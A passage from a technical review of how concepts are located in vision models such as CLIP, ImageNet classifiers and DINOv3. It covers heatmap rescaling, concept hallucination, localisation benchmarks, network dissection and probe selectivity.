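Colour words scored best on both measures. The scores themselves are harder to interpret. Neither a map nor a mask has negative values, so their cosine can be fairly high even when they agree little, and the correlations are close to zero even for colour.

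The score also depends on how many objects match the word. If a map evenly covers ten objects of equal size, its cosine with a mask of five of them is $\sqrt{5/10}\approx0.71$, but with a mask of one it is only $\sqrt{1/10}\approx0.32$. CLEVR has eight colours and two materials, so a colour usually matches fewer objects than a material does. Colour is therefore the harder test, and its lead over material is probably real. The material score is lower than a map that covers every object evenly would get if half the objects were rubber.

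Location words seemed to have no effect. Adding "left" to "sphere" didn't bring the map closer to the sphere on the left.

Attributes also affect how to read a map for a longer phrase. In a photo of several horses, none of them white, the map for "white" highlighted nothing, but the map for "white horse" highlighted horses. Across 60 photos, Zhao and colleagues found that the map for a phrase closely resembled the sum of the maps for its words. For adjective-noun phrases, the average cosine similarity between the phrase map and the sum was 0.975 when the adjective fitted the photo and 0.948 when it didn't. Multiplying the word maps instead, which would keep only places that match both words, gave 0.787 and 0.581.

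A phrase map is thus closer to "white or horse" than to "white and horse", so a user can't tell from the highlighted horse whether the adjective is right. The scores provide a hint, because a phrase with a wrong word usually scored lower than the noun alone, and one with a fitting word usually scored higher.

### What lies outside the training of CLIP?

Unlike an ImageNet classifier, CLIP has no fixed label set and can compute a score for any phrase. The remaining question is whether a concept appeared in the training captions or images. Radford and colleagues didn't publish CLIP's training pairs, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that "foldable smartphone" was missing from them. Some other versions of CLIP were trained on LAION-2B, whose captions were published, so anyone can search them for a word. Even if the word is missing, the images may still show the thing it names.

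Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their method to words. Among the 1,000 most frequent words in COCO captions, CLIP's matching score depended more on concrete words than on abstract ones, and concreteness explained 32 percent of the variation. To test whether concrete words were simply more common in training, they counted words in OpenWebText, a collection of web page text, because they didn't have CLIP's captions. They found no obvious relation between frequency and importance, but web pages aren't captions, so this is weak evidence about CLIP's own training.

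A word's presence in training also doesn't guarantee that CLIP can locate its meaning. Many of CLIP's hundreds of millions of training captions must contain "left" or "small", yet those words scored poorly in the CLEVR test. Still, a good map for "smile" is less surprising from CLIP than from an ImageNet classifier, because CLIP's training rewarded it for representing whatever captions mention.

Specialist images give a better idea of how CLIP handles material its training barely covered. For a chest X-ray and a sentence from its description, Grad-ECLIP showed that the original CLIP matched the whole lobe of the lung, mainly to the words "lobe" and "defined". A version fine-tuned on chest X-rays highlighted the abnormal area and matched it to "opacities".

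## Do classifiers encode concepts that were never in their labels?

Unlike CLIP, an ImageNet classifier learns only from photos and class labels. Its features still carry information about many other concepts, mostly ones that help tell the labelled classes apart.

### Why labels can teach unlabelled concepts

Training rewards a classifier for the right label but doesn't specify how to find it. A wheel detector helps with many classes of vehicle and a fur detector with many classes of mammal, so channels for such parts and textures are useful. Channels for settings such as snow can help in the same way.

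Shared channels also bring similar classes close together. Suppose a toy classifier has three channels, for fur, pointed ears and wheels. A tiger cat gets the features (3, 2, 0), a boxer (3, 0, 0) and a pickup truck (0, 0, 3). The cat is at a distance of 2 from the boxer and 4.7 from the truck. The fur channel alone separates the two animals from the truck, though no label groups the animals together.

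Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, looked for this effect in a scene classifier trained to recognise 205 kinds of places from 2.4 million photos with no object labels. They took photos with outlined objects and kept removing whichever object mattered least to the correct scene's score, until the classifier got the scene wrong. Paintings remained in 81 percent of art galleries and the bed in 87 percent of bedrooms, so the classifier apparently recognised bedrooms largely by their beds.

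### Units that detect objects

Zhou and colleagues then examined the classifier's last pooling layer, which has 256 units, or channels. For each unit, they showed people the 60 image regions that activated it most and asked for a common theme. Fifteen units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. Another 115 units didn't detect objects.

The number of units per object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object was the best clue. So an object's usefulness for assigning the labels was a better predictor of what the classifier learned than its frequency was, and a common but uninformative object may get no unit.

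Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of units. They collected images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and textures. For each unit $k$, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all places. The places above the threshold form a mask $M_k$, which they compared with the marked area $L_c$ of each concept $c$, over all images:

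$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum|M_k\cup L_c|}.$$

The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector if its score was above 0.04. For two regions of equal size, an overlap of only 8 percent of each region is enough.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low, yet reports that few units pass it and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The threshold is stricter than it looks, though, because a unit can highlight only 0.5 percent of locations. If a concept covers 5 percent of the image area, even a unit that responds to nothing else scores only about 0.1. Human raters also accepted 71 percent of the automatic names for the units that people could interpret in a scene classifier's last convolutional layer, compared with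 91 percent of names written by people.

The many unmatched concepts may each be spread over several units. Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are special by rotating a scene classifier's features, replacing each channel with a random mixture of all channels. Rotation loses no information, so a network could classify equally well from the rotated features, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Counting single-unit detectors can therefore miss much of what the features encode. A linear translator reads mixtures of channels, so refitting it after a rotation would give the same maps.

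### What Text-To-Concept recognised

Moayeri and colleagues used their linear translator to test many more concepts. For each image, they picked the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. Apart from the CLIP baseline, their models had about 25 million weights and were trained only on ImageNet. Some were trained with labels, and others were self-supervised, meaning they were trained on images alone, for example by giving altered versions of the same photo similar vectors.

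| Kind of concept | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping of labelled classes | 17 broad groups, such as turtles and lizards | 85% correct for self-supervised vision transformers (chance: 6%) |
| Attribute | 28 attributes of the RIVAL10 photos | AUROC of 0.8 for a ResNet-50 (chance: 0.5) |
| Attribute | 11 colours | Most models beat the CLIP baseline |
| Of little use on ImageNet | Digits | Most models barely above chance |

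AUROC is the probability that a random image with an attribute scores higher than a random image without it. About 72 percent of the RIVAL10 attributes had an AUROC of at least 0.75. Parts had the highest AUROCs, which were nearly perfect, and colours had the lowest.

The poor scores for colours seem to contradict the good result in the separate colour test, but that test used only 11 images, each filled with a single colour. One more correct answer raises the accuracy by 9 percentage points, and the model never has to distinguish two colours in the same image. I would not conclude from this test that ImageNet classifiers encode colours better than CLIP does.

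### What the failure on digits adds

The digit tests used handwritten digits and photos of house numbers. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models don't encode what distinguishes one digit from another, since this would hardly help on ImageNet. That fits DeViL's result: it located the written word "pizza" with CLIP backbones but not with an ImageNet ResNet-50.

The failure makes the successes more convincing, because a test that always succeeds provides no evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier has a 50 percent chance of encoding some concept, and that the test succeeds 90 percent of the time when the classifier encodes it. If the test also succeeds 90 percent of the time when the classifier doesn't, a success leaves the probability at 50 percent. If it succeeds only 30 percent of the time in that case, a success raises the probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent.

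It is hard to say how much the digits lower that second figure. CLIP also recognises digits poorly, though much better than the other models do, so part of the failure may come from its text vectors. The translator may also contribute, because it learned from ImageNet photos, few of which are about digits. A cleaner test would use a concept that CLIP recognises well and a classifier that can't have learned it.

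Network dissection provides a case of this sort without CLIP. Bau and colleagues examined a network that had learned to add colour to black-and-white photos. Because its input never contained colour, we know in advance that the method should fail to find colour detectors, and it found almost none. This result doesn't show whether a translator would also fail on such a network.

### Could the labelled classes explain the successes?

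The class labels determine the groupings, so a label-trained classifier's success on the groupings is weak evidence that it encodes anything beyond the labels. The self-supervised transformers were trained without labels, so their 85 percent is stronger evidence that features can encode the groupings without labels, provided that the groupings didn't come from the translator.

The RIVAL10 attributes have a similar problem. The photos show ten classes, such as trucks and ships, and the attributes are so closely tied to them that a linear model can predict the class from the true attributes with 94.5 percent accuracy. A score for "wings" that only detected birds and planes would look nearly perfect. Colours vary more within a class. In a set with equal numbers of ships and trucks, where 60 percent of the ships and 40 percent of the trucks were blue, a score that only separated ships from trucks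 would reach an AUROC of 0.6 for "blue". Features that carry little besides the class should therefore give high AUROCs for parts and low ones for colours.

Comparing images within one class avoids this problem. Moayeri and colleagues ranked photos of American lobsters by their similarity to "red food", and uncooked lobsters came last. All these photos have the same label, so the label can't explain the order. However, this is a selected example without a score.

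In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this more systematically. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. Late in training, the features of images with the same label tend to shrink towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse, so there was reason to expect the network to lose the difference between airplanes and dogs.

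The features did shrink, but each merged pair of classes still formed two clusters. Yang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split every merged class in two without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten clusters. After they matched the clusters to the original classes, the classifier got over 93 percent of the test images right, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels.

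The network could presumably separate airplanes from dogs more easily because they look so different. When Yang and colleagues used the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100 as labels, the network separated bicycles from buses but failed to separate bicycles from motorcycles or crabs from lobsters. The architecture also matters, since they found the hidden clusters in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design.

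*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reports that training on 11 broad ImageNet classes gave worse features for distinguishing the 1,000 original classes than training without labels. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, raising the share of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same original class from 42.8 percent without labels to 51.4 percent.

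Even training on all 1,000 ImageNet labels doesn't always produce features that are useful for other tasks. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 networks on 12 other datasets. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had more useful features (a correlation of 0.99), but ImageNet training barely helped on two small datasets that each contain very similar classes. Some training techniques also raised ImageNet accuracy slightly while making the features much worse for other tasks. Two classifiers with almost the same accuracy can therefore encode different things, so a result for one ResNet-50 may not hold for another.

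### Concepts at single places

Text-To-Concept's tests used whole images, but recent work on self-supervised models looks for concepts at single places. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied DINOv3, a large self-supervised vision transformer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector $f$ of each patch as a combination of a few learned patterns:

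$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(f-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat f=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Training brings $\hat f$ close to $f$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. The autoencoder has 16,384 patterns, and the best version uses only 64 of them for any one patch. Beattie and colleagues trained it on ImageNet photos without labels and checked its patterns against ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects. They counted a class as covered if a single pattern picked out its patches with an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

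| Vision model | Method | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | k-means clustering | 2.6% |
| DINOv3 | Principal component analysis | 7.9% |
| DINOv3 | Simple sparse autoencoder | 26.4% |
| DINOv3 | Best sparse autoencoder | 57.6% |
| Perception Encoder | Best type of sparse autoencoder | 9.2% |

Some matches could be luck, since there are 16,384 patterns, but k-means had just as many clusters and covered almost nothing. The low figure for Perception Encoder is harder to interpret, because this model learned from images with text and very likely encodes many of these objects. Beattie and colleagues suggest that self-supervised features are easier to split into sparse patterns. As with the rotated units, a concept without a pattern of its own may still be in the features.

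The method also found finer details, covering seven of ten body parts after training on fish photos, though parts that fill few patches were much harder to recover. In a third experiment, Beattie and colleagues looked for patterns that distinguish pairs of butterfly species that mimic each other. For each of three pairs, an expert co-author examined the top five patterns and matched 60 to 100 percent of them to known traits, such as the fringe of the hindwing.

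These results differ greatly from those of Bau and colleagues, who in 2017 found many texture detectors but few object detectors in self-supervised networks. Beattie and colleagues didn't test label-trained classifiers, so the question remains open for those models. What a model encodes depends on its training. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which fits one shared set of patterns to several models, found patterns for depth, perspective and tilt that only DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, used. Other patterns occurred only in SigLIP, which was trained on captions, and responded both to a thing and to its written name.

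Sparse autoencoders find patterns without naming them. In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) connected DINOv2 to words by training a text encoder to match its frozen features. They report leading results in classification and in outlining the region for a phrase. However, *dinov3.seg* (2026) explains that the method also adds small transformer blocks on top of the frozen network, and these could compute part of what the text matches. In *Talking to DINO*, Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) instead learned a mapping from CLIP's text vectors to DINOv2's patch features and left both networks unchanged. This is the Talk2DINO model whose patches gave much better region captions than CLIP's. Its maps are more direct evidence of what DINOv2 encodes, because nothing transforms the patch features before the comparison.

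For label-trained classifiers, TextUnlock comes closest to this. Sammani and colleagues queried ImageNet classifiers with 20,000 common English words, after removing class names, their synonyms and broader terms such as "fish". They then predicted the class from the scores of the remaining words, and did so more accurately than methods that rely on CLIP. But the accuracy says little about whether the individual scores are right. With $\tilde f$ for the translated feature, and the text vectors of the words and classes as the rows of $C$ and $U$, the class scores are

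$$\tilde f\,C^{\top}C\,U^{\top}.$$

If $C^{\top}C$ were the identity matrix, these would simply be TextUnlock's ordinary class scores, whatever the words meant.

The text encoder can also supply a concept by association. Sammani and colleagues mention that "orange" may lie close to "goldfish" in the encoder's space, and they rely on this kind of closeness to extend the method to new words. In the extreme case, the translator would give every goldfish photo the vector for "goldfish", so all of them would get the same high score for "orange", even a photo of a white goldfish.

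## Does a highlighted region mean that the concept is there?

If a map for "orange" highlights a white goldfish, anyone who looks at the photo can see the mistake. Mistakes are harder to notice when the reader doesn't know the answer, as when a doctor queries an X-ray for a fine crack. The doctor then relies on the content claim that the image contains the concept and that the concept is at the highlighted place, and the map can be wrong about either.

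### How much of the photo affects one place?

The vector at each place in ResNet-50's last feature map depends on an area much larger than its own patch of 32 by 32 pixels. This area is called the *receptive field*. A filter that is three places wide also reads from the neighbours on each side, so every such layer widens the receptive field. If $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field after layer $l$, $k_l$ the width of that layer's filters, and $d_{l-1}$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring places in its input, then

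$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,d_{l-1}.$$

In the last part of the network, neighbouring places are 32 pixels apart, so each 3 by 3 filter adds 64 pixels. For the original ResNet-50, the formula gives these widths at the three layers that DeViL describes:

| Layer | Width of the receptive field |
|---|---|
| 21 | 99 pixels |
| 39 | 291 pixels |
| 49 | 483 pixels |

Because the photo is only 224 pixels wide, every vector in layer 49 can depend on every pixel, even a vector in a corner of the grid.

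Nearby pixels usually count for more, because they reach the vector by more routes. Suppose a row of numbers passes through three layers, each of which replaces every number with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Each final number depends on seven of the original numbers, with weights of 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 out of 27, so the middle one counts seven times as much as those at the ends. But trained filters aren't plain averages, and a striking object far away may still have a strong effect.

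Dani and colleagues tested how local DeViL's descriptions are, using CLIP's version of ResNet-50, whose receptive fields are slightly smaller. They used DeViL to describe the vector closest to the centre of the photo at each layer. They then cut squares of 32, 64 and 128 pixels from the centre and used CLIP to check which of these crops, or the full image, best matched each description. Descriptions from layer 21 most often matched the 64-pixel crop, and those from later layers matched larger ones. At layer 49, the description of the single central vector best matched the full image.

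DeViL learned from captions of whole images, which may bias its descriptions towards the full image regardless of what the vector contains. The layer 21 result is more convincing because it goes against this bias. The layer 49 maps vary from place to place, so that layer's vectors still carry some local information, but a highlight in these maps could come partly from something elsewhere in the photo.

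The heatmap also looks more precise than it is. To draw it, software stretches the 7 by 7 grid over 224 by 224 pixels and fills in the values between the places. If one place has a value of 1 and its neighbours have 0, the result is a smooth bump 64 pixels wide, although the network computed only one number there. Its outline comes from the stretching and doesn't follow the edges of any object. A map on this grid might show that a smile is somewhere on the face, but it can't separate the mouth from the cheeks.

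A transformer such as CLIP ViT-B/16 has a finer grid of 14 by 14 patches, but it mixes information between locations more freely. Each attention layer, even the first, lets every patch read from every other patch, however distant. Some patches also end up with unusually large vectors that store information about the whole image. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) calls these pseudo-registers and treats their locations as meaningless. It removes them from a map by replacing each value with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. For example, a value of 5 surrounded by eight values of 0.1 becomes 0.1. The filter would also erase a real object that fills only one patch.

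### Bright corners in photos of buildings

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a highlight that was clearly in the wrong place. They trained linear probes for 148 kinds of objects on a late layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, each with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. These probes have a separate weight for every channel at every place, about 100,000 weights in all. With $v_k(x,y)$ for the weights, $f_k(x,y)$ for the features and $b$ for the probe's constant, their concept localisation map is

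$$\phi(x,y)=\frac{b}{49}+\sum_k v_k(x,y)\,f_k(x,y).$$

The values add up to the probe's score. Unlike in a class activation map, the weights can differ between locations, so the same feature can count as evidence in one location but not in another.

For "building", the maps often highlighted an upper corner of the photo. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting sky, since outdoor photos are more likely to show a building. But they note that a sky detector should highlight all of the sky, not just one corner. The cause may be padding, the zeros that the network adds around the edge of the grid so that its filters can be applied there. Padding makes places at the border look different from the rest, which can let the network detect where the border is.

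Cropping the photo could separate the two explanations, because the highlight should move with the sky if the probe responds to sky and stay in the corner if it responds to the border. Probes that use the same weights at every position showed the pattern much less often. Text-To-Concept's translator also uses the same weights at every position, so its maps should be less prone to this error.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also measured how much of the positive evidence in each map fell inside the object's outline. It was 16 percent for the ordinary probes, 19 percent for probes with the same weights everywhere, and 23 percent for the best probes, which learned from the outlines. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how large the objects are, because a map with the same value everywhere would score the object's share of the image. A score of 16 percent would beat that uniform map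 if the object covered 2 percent of the photo, but not if it covered 30 percent.

A test with new backgrounds suggests more clearly that the ordinary probes recognised many objects by their surroundings. When the researchers replaced everything around the objects with parts of other images, these probes' accuracy fell from 83 to 55 percent, where guessing would give 50. Such composite images look unnatural, which may also lower accuracy. But the probes that learned from outlines fell only from 63 to 59 percent on the same features, so the unnatural look probably isn't the main reason for the larger drop.

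### Every map has a brightest spot

Whether the concept is in the photo at all is a separate problem, and the usual way of colouring maps hides it. Many methods, including LeGrad, rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

$$m(x,y)=\frac{s(x,y)-\min s}{\max s-\min s},$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the raw score. In this invented example, someone queries a photo of a dog for "dog" and for "foldable smartphone":

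| Place | Cosine for "dog" | Rescaled | Cosine for "foldable smartphone" | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 0.31 | 1 | 0.209 | 1 |
| Dog's back | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.207 | 0.75 |
| Fence | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.25 |
| Grass | 0.15 | 0 | 0.201 | 0 |

The two heatmaps are identical, although the cosines for "dog" cover a range 20 times as wide as those for "foldable smartphone". In the smartphone heatmap, a cosine difference of 0.002 shifts a location's colour by a quarter of the scale, so the pattern may be little more than noise.

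Replacing negative values with zero, as Grad-CAM does, helps only if zero separates presence from absence. It doesn't for CLIP's cosine similarities, which are usually positive even when the text doesn't fit the image. Grad-CAM maps can also highlight a region when the concept is absent, if a few tiny positive values remain and the software stretches them to the full range.

### Concept hallucination

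Raw scores would solve the problem if they were reliably higher when the concept is present. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this for CLIP because many classifiers now use CLIP's concept scores as input. They call it *concept hallucination* when CLIP infers a concept from its context rather than from its presence in the image.

For each test, they chose a concept, a class that normally has it and a class that doesn't. This gave them three groups of images. For "tail", these might be foxes with visible tails, foxes whose tails are out of view, and a class of things without tails. They repeated each test ten times with random samples from three collections: ImageNet with marked object parts, CUB (photos of birds) and MonumAI (photos of monuments). The scores in the table appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

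| Collection | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class, no concept | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of cases in which the images without the concept had the higher average. On CUB it was 50 percent, which is chance level. Whether a body part was visible changed the average score by only 0.03, and in the wrong direction, while changing the class lowered it by almost 3 points. CLIP's score for a part of a bird therefore mostly reflects whether the photo shows the right kind of bird.

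Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Photos in which a part is out of view are more often close-ups, which tend to get higher scores, and this could hide a real effect of the missing part. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that CLIP ignores tails, but someone who has only the score can't correct for close-ups either.

The experiment used scores for whole images, but it also matters for maps. Kazmierczak and colleagues computed maps with the text-based decomposition of CLIP, whose values add up to the image's score apart from a remainder. On ImageNet, these maps ranked the pixels of object parts well, with a mean average precision of 87.7 percent. Yet the score did not separate photos with a visible part from photos of the same class without one (AUROC 0.495, where chance is 0.5). A method can therefore locate a part well when it is present but be useless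 for deciding whether it is present.

Their own method, CHILI, tries to separate the two kinds of evidence. It gives more weight to attention heads whose maps overlap with the outlines of concepts in a set of marked images, and treats the rest as context. This raised the AUROC to 0.596 on ImageNet, 0.587 on MonumAI and 0.533 on CUB. An AUROC of 0.6 still means that a photo without the part ranks above one with it in 40 percent of comparisons. They report that the pseudo-registers alone did about as well as the full score, and conclude that pseudo-registers contain information prone to hallucination. This is weak evidence, since both were close to chance.

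*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports similar mistakes. For photos that CLIP classified as "sea", the ten most important concepts included "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", neither of which was visible. The method multiplies the image's score for each concept by the class name's score for that concept. The class name therefore raises the scores of concepts associated with "sea", whatever the photo shows.

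### The right place but the wrong answer

A map can highlight an animal strongly for the wrong word. In a photo of one animal shown by Dani and colleagues, DeViL highlighted the same region strongly for both "horse" and "cow". They attribute this to the vision model, because CLIP also gave both words substantial probability when those were the only options, with 66.65 percent for "horse" and 33.35 percent for "cow". CLIP multiplies its cosines by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so odds of two to one correspond to a difference of only $\ln 2/100\approx0.007$ between the cosines. Rescaling each map separately would remove such a difference.

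Questions about medical images raise the same difficulty. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) present a radiology model that answers questions about X-rays and drafts reports. They examine Grad-CAM heatmaps that depend on the question, and when scoring the model's reports, they also check for contradictions about whether a finding is present or absent. A heatmap can't show this difference. For the question "Is there a fracture in the wrist?", a good map covers the wrist whether or not the bone is broken.

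A test that only checks the location would therefore count the map as correct even if the model gave the wrong answer. The model may have used the right region but misjudged what it showed. Or the map may have responded to the word "wrist" and would have looked the same for a question about a swelling or a metal plate. Asking those other questions about the same X-ray would help show which explanation is right.

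A missing highlight doesn't prove that the concept is absent either. DeViL failed to recognise an American Staffordshire terrier by its breed name, although the CLIP model it was describing gave that breed a 44 percent probability among the ImageNet classes. Dani and colleagues attribute the failure to DeViL. Breed names are rare in its training captions, and "dog" worked well on the same photo.

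### What localisation benchmarks leave out

Researchers usually test maps by comparing them with outlines or marked points, but good results don't show that a highlight is a reliable sign that the concept is present. The largest open-vocabulary test of LeGrad shows why. Bousselham and colleagues used the validation set of OpenImages V7, which has 36,702 images and 5,827 labels. In each image, people had marked points on and off an object. The researchers drew a map for each label, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and counted everything above 0.5 as highlighted.

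"Open-Vocabulary Attribution Maps" queries only the classes that appear in each image. The points outside the object show whether a highlight spills into the background, but the test can't detect false alarms for absent classes. Adding absent classes wouldn't work without changing the method, because the rescaling sets the highest value in every map to 1. Every absent class would produce a highlighted region, and all the methods would have a false alarm rate of 100 percent.

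The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. In the table below, raw attention and rollout are maps made only from the transformer's attention weights, without the query, so they look the same for "dog" and "smartphone". ImageNet-Segmentation contains 4,276 photos with outlined objects. All figures are percentages for CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | Uses the query | ImageNet-Segmentation, average precision | ImageNet-Segmentation, overlap | OpenImages V7, overlap at points |
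|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | No | 76.1 | 43.8 | 0.9 |
| Rollout | No | 74.5 | 40.6 | 8.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 70.3 | 44.5 | 8.7 |
| Text-based decomposition | Yes | 81.4 | 40.3 | 9.4 |
| LeGrad | Yes | 82.5 | 58.7 | 48.4 |

On ImageNet-Segmentation, both maps that ignore the query had a higher average precision than Grad-CAM. Most of these photos have one main object, so a map can do well by highlighting whatever stands out, and a good score is weak evidence that the map responds to the word. Many images in OpenImages have several labelled things, which should make it a better test, but rollout still did as well as Grad-CAM there.

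LeGrad's large lead on OpenImages may be partly due to the threshold of 0.5. Average precision depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, and by that measure LeGrad and the text-based decomposition were almost equal on ImageNet-Segmentation. Their overlap scores, which depend on the threshold, differed by 18 points. If a map has one very bright pixel, rescaling pushes most of the object below 0.5, even when the map ranks all of it above the background. Choosing a threshold separately for each method would show how much of the lead remains.

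### One concept that is there and one that isn't

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* comes closer to testing for false alarms. It uses photos of the indigo bunting, a blue bird with no red face, and compares the maps for "a blue-gray body" and "a red face" with the bird's outline.

| Measure | "A blue-gray body" | "A red face" |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest place is on the bird | 96.7% | 1.7% |
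| Share of the map's total value on the bird | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Overlap between the bird and the brightest 10% of the map | 42.3% | 1.9% |

The difference is very large, but the measures only show whether the map highlights the bird. A map for "a red face" that brightly highlighted a leaf in the background would get the same low scores as a blank map. The 1.7 percent suggests, however, that many of the maps were blank. If the brightest place were random, its chance of landing on the bird would be about equal to the bird's share of the photo, which is surely more than 1.7 percent. In a blank map, software that looks for the highest value typically returns the first place, in the upper left corner, where there is rarely a bird. Publishing the highest raw value in each map would show whether the maps were blank.

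The maps can be blank because the method subtracts each patch's average score, here taken over about 5,000 concepts, and then sets negative values to zero. So "a red face" is highlighted only where it fits better than the average concept. This safeguard is useful but not strict, because most of the 5,000 concepts have nothing to do with birds. The test also covers only one species and a hand-picked phrase that contradicts its colour. A harder test would use something that often appears near the bird but is missing from the photo, such as "a nest".

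### How to check for false alarms

The easiest improvement is to leave the scores unscaled and use one colour scale for the same query across many photos. A photo without a smartphone should then look pale beside photos that show one. A reader with only one photo can at least print the highest and lowest scores next to the map.

*Control queries* are phrases for things that are absent from the photo or irrelevant to it. Their maps show what a meaningless result looks like, so a highlight means little if a control query produces the same one. For a photo of a dog on a sofa, "submarine" is too easy a test. "Cat" and "cushion" are better controls if the photo contains neither, because a method that relies on context is likely to highlight something for them.

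Comparing competing phrases can also reveal a wrong name. One can convert the scores for "horse" and "cow" at each place into probabilities that add up to 1, instead of drawing a separate map for each word. The name of the animal in DeViL's photo would then look uncertain. But a word can get a high probability even where neither word fits. If a patch of sky has a cosine of 0.20 with "dog" and 0.19 with "cat", multiplying by 100 and applying a softmax makes it 73 percent "dog". The list of phrases therefore has to cover the rest of the photo too, with words such as "sky" and "grass".

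A threshold on the raw score gives a yes-or-no answer. To set one for "foldable smartphone", a researcher would collect images that contain no such phone, draw the map for each, and record its highest score. A threshold that only 5 percent of these images exceed should produce a false alarm in about 5 percent of similar images. Setting the threshold from the scores of single places instead would cause more false alarms, because each image has many places that could exceed it. If each place has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, and the places are independent, the chance that at least one of 49 exceeds it is $1-0.99^{49}$, or 39 percent. With the 196 patches of CLIP ViT-B/16, it is 86 percent. Neighbouring places are not independent, so the real figures would be lower, but still well above 1 percent.

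How well a threshold works depends on the images used to set it, as the CUB results of Kazmierczak and colleagues illustrate. If the scores in each of their groups follow a bell curve and the variation they report is the spread between images, a threshold that only 5 percent of the other class exceeds would be about 16.1. About 38 percent of the photos with the visible part would exceed it, but so would the same percentage of photos of the same class without it. The images used to set a threshold should therefore resemble the photo being tested in everything except the concept. ImageNet has only one label per photo, so someone usually has to pick these images by eye.

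## Could the concept come from the translator instead of the classifier?

A translator can produce a score for "snow" from features that don't respond to snow. Suppose an ImageNet classifier has a channel that separates huskies from other dogs, but none for snow. Huskies often stand in snow, and the translator can learn this association from captions or from CLIP's image vectors. It would then turn evidence of a husky into evidence of snow.

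An invented example shows how convincing the result can look. Of 100 husky photos, 80 show snow, and of 100 photos of other dogs, 10 do. The classifier's only feature is 1 for a husky and 0 for any other dog. A translator that minimises the squared error outputs each group's average, which is 0.8 for every husky and 0.1 for every other dog. These scores separate photos with snow from photos without it with an AUROC of 0.85. Among the huskies alone, the AUROC is 0.5, because every husky scores 0.8 whether or not the photo shows snow.

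These features carry information about snow in a weak sense, because the breed makes snow more likely. But they wouldn't change if the snow were gone, as someone who takes the map to show what the features encode would expect.

If the map for "snow" highlights the dog and not the ground, the translator is probably relying on the dog. But a highlight on the ground doesn't show that the translator is relying on the snow, because the vectors in late layers depend on most of the photo. A place on the snowy ground may have a high value because its vector also contains information about the husky next to it.

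### Larger translators can supply more

A more flexible translator can more easily add something that the features lack. The risk is therefore higher for the small network in TextUnlock than for an affine translator, and higher still for DeViL's transformer, which feeds a language model that already associates huskies with snow.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this effect for probes on ELMo, an early language model. The probes predicted a word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

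| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. When selectivity is low, the features may still have the property, but the probe's accuracy can't show whether they do, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

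Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help. With 40 percent dropout, the selectivity of a probe with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4. DeViL uses dropout for a different purpose and removes whole vectors, but this result is a reason not to count its dropout as a safeguard.

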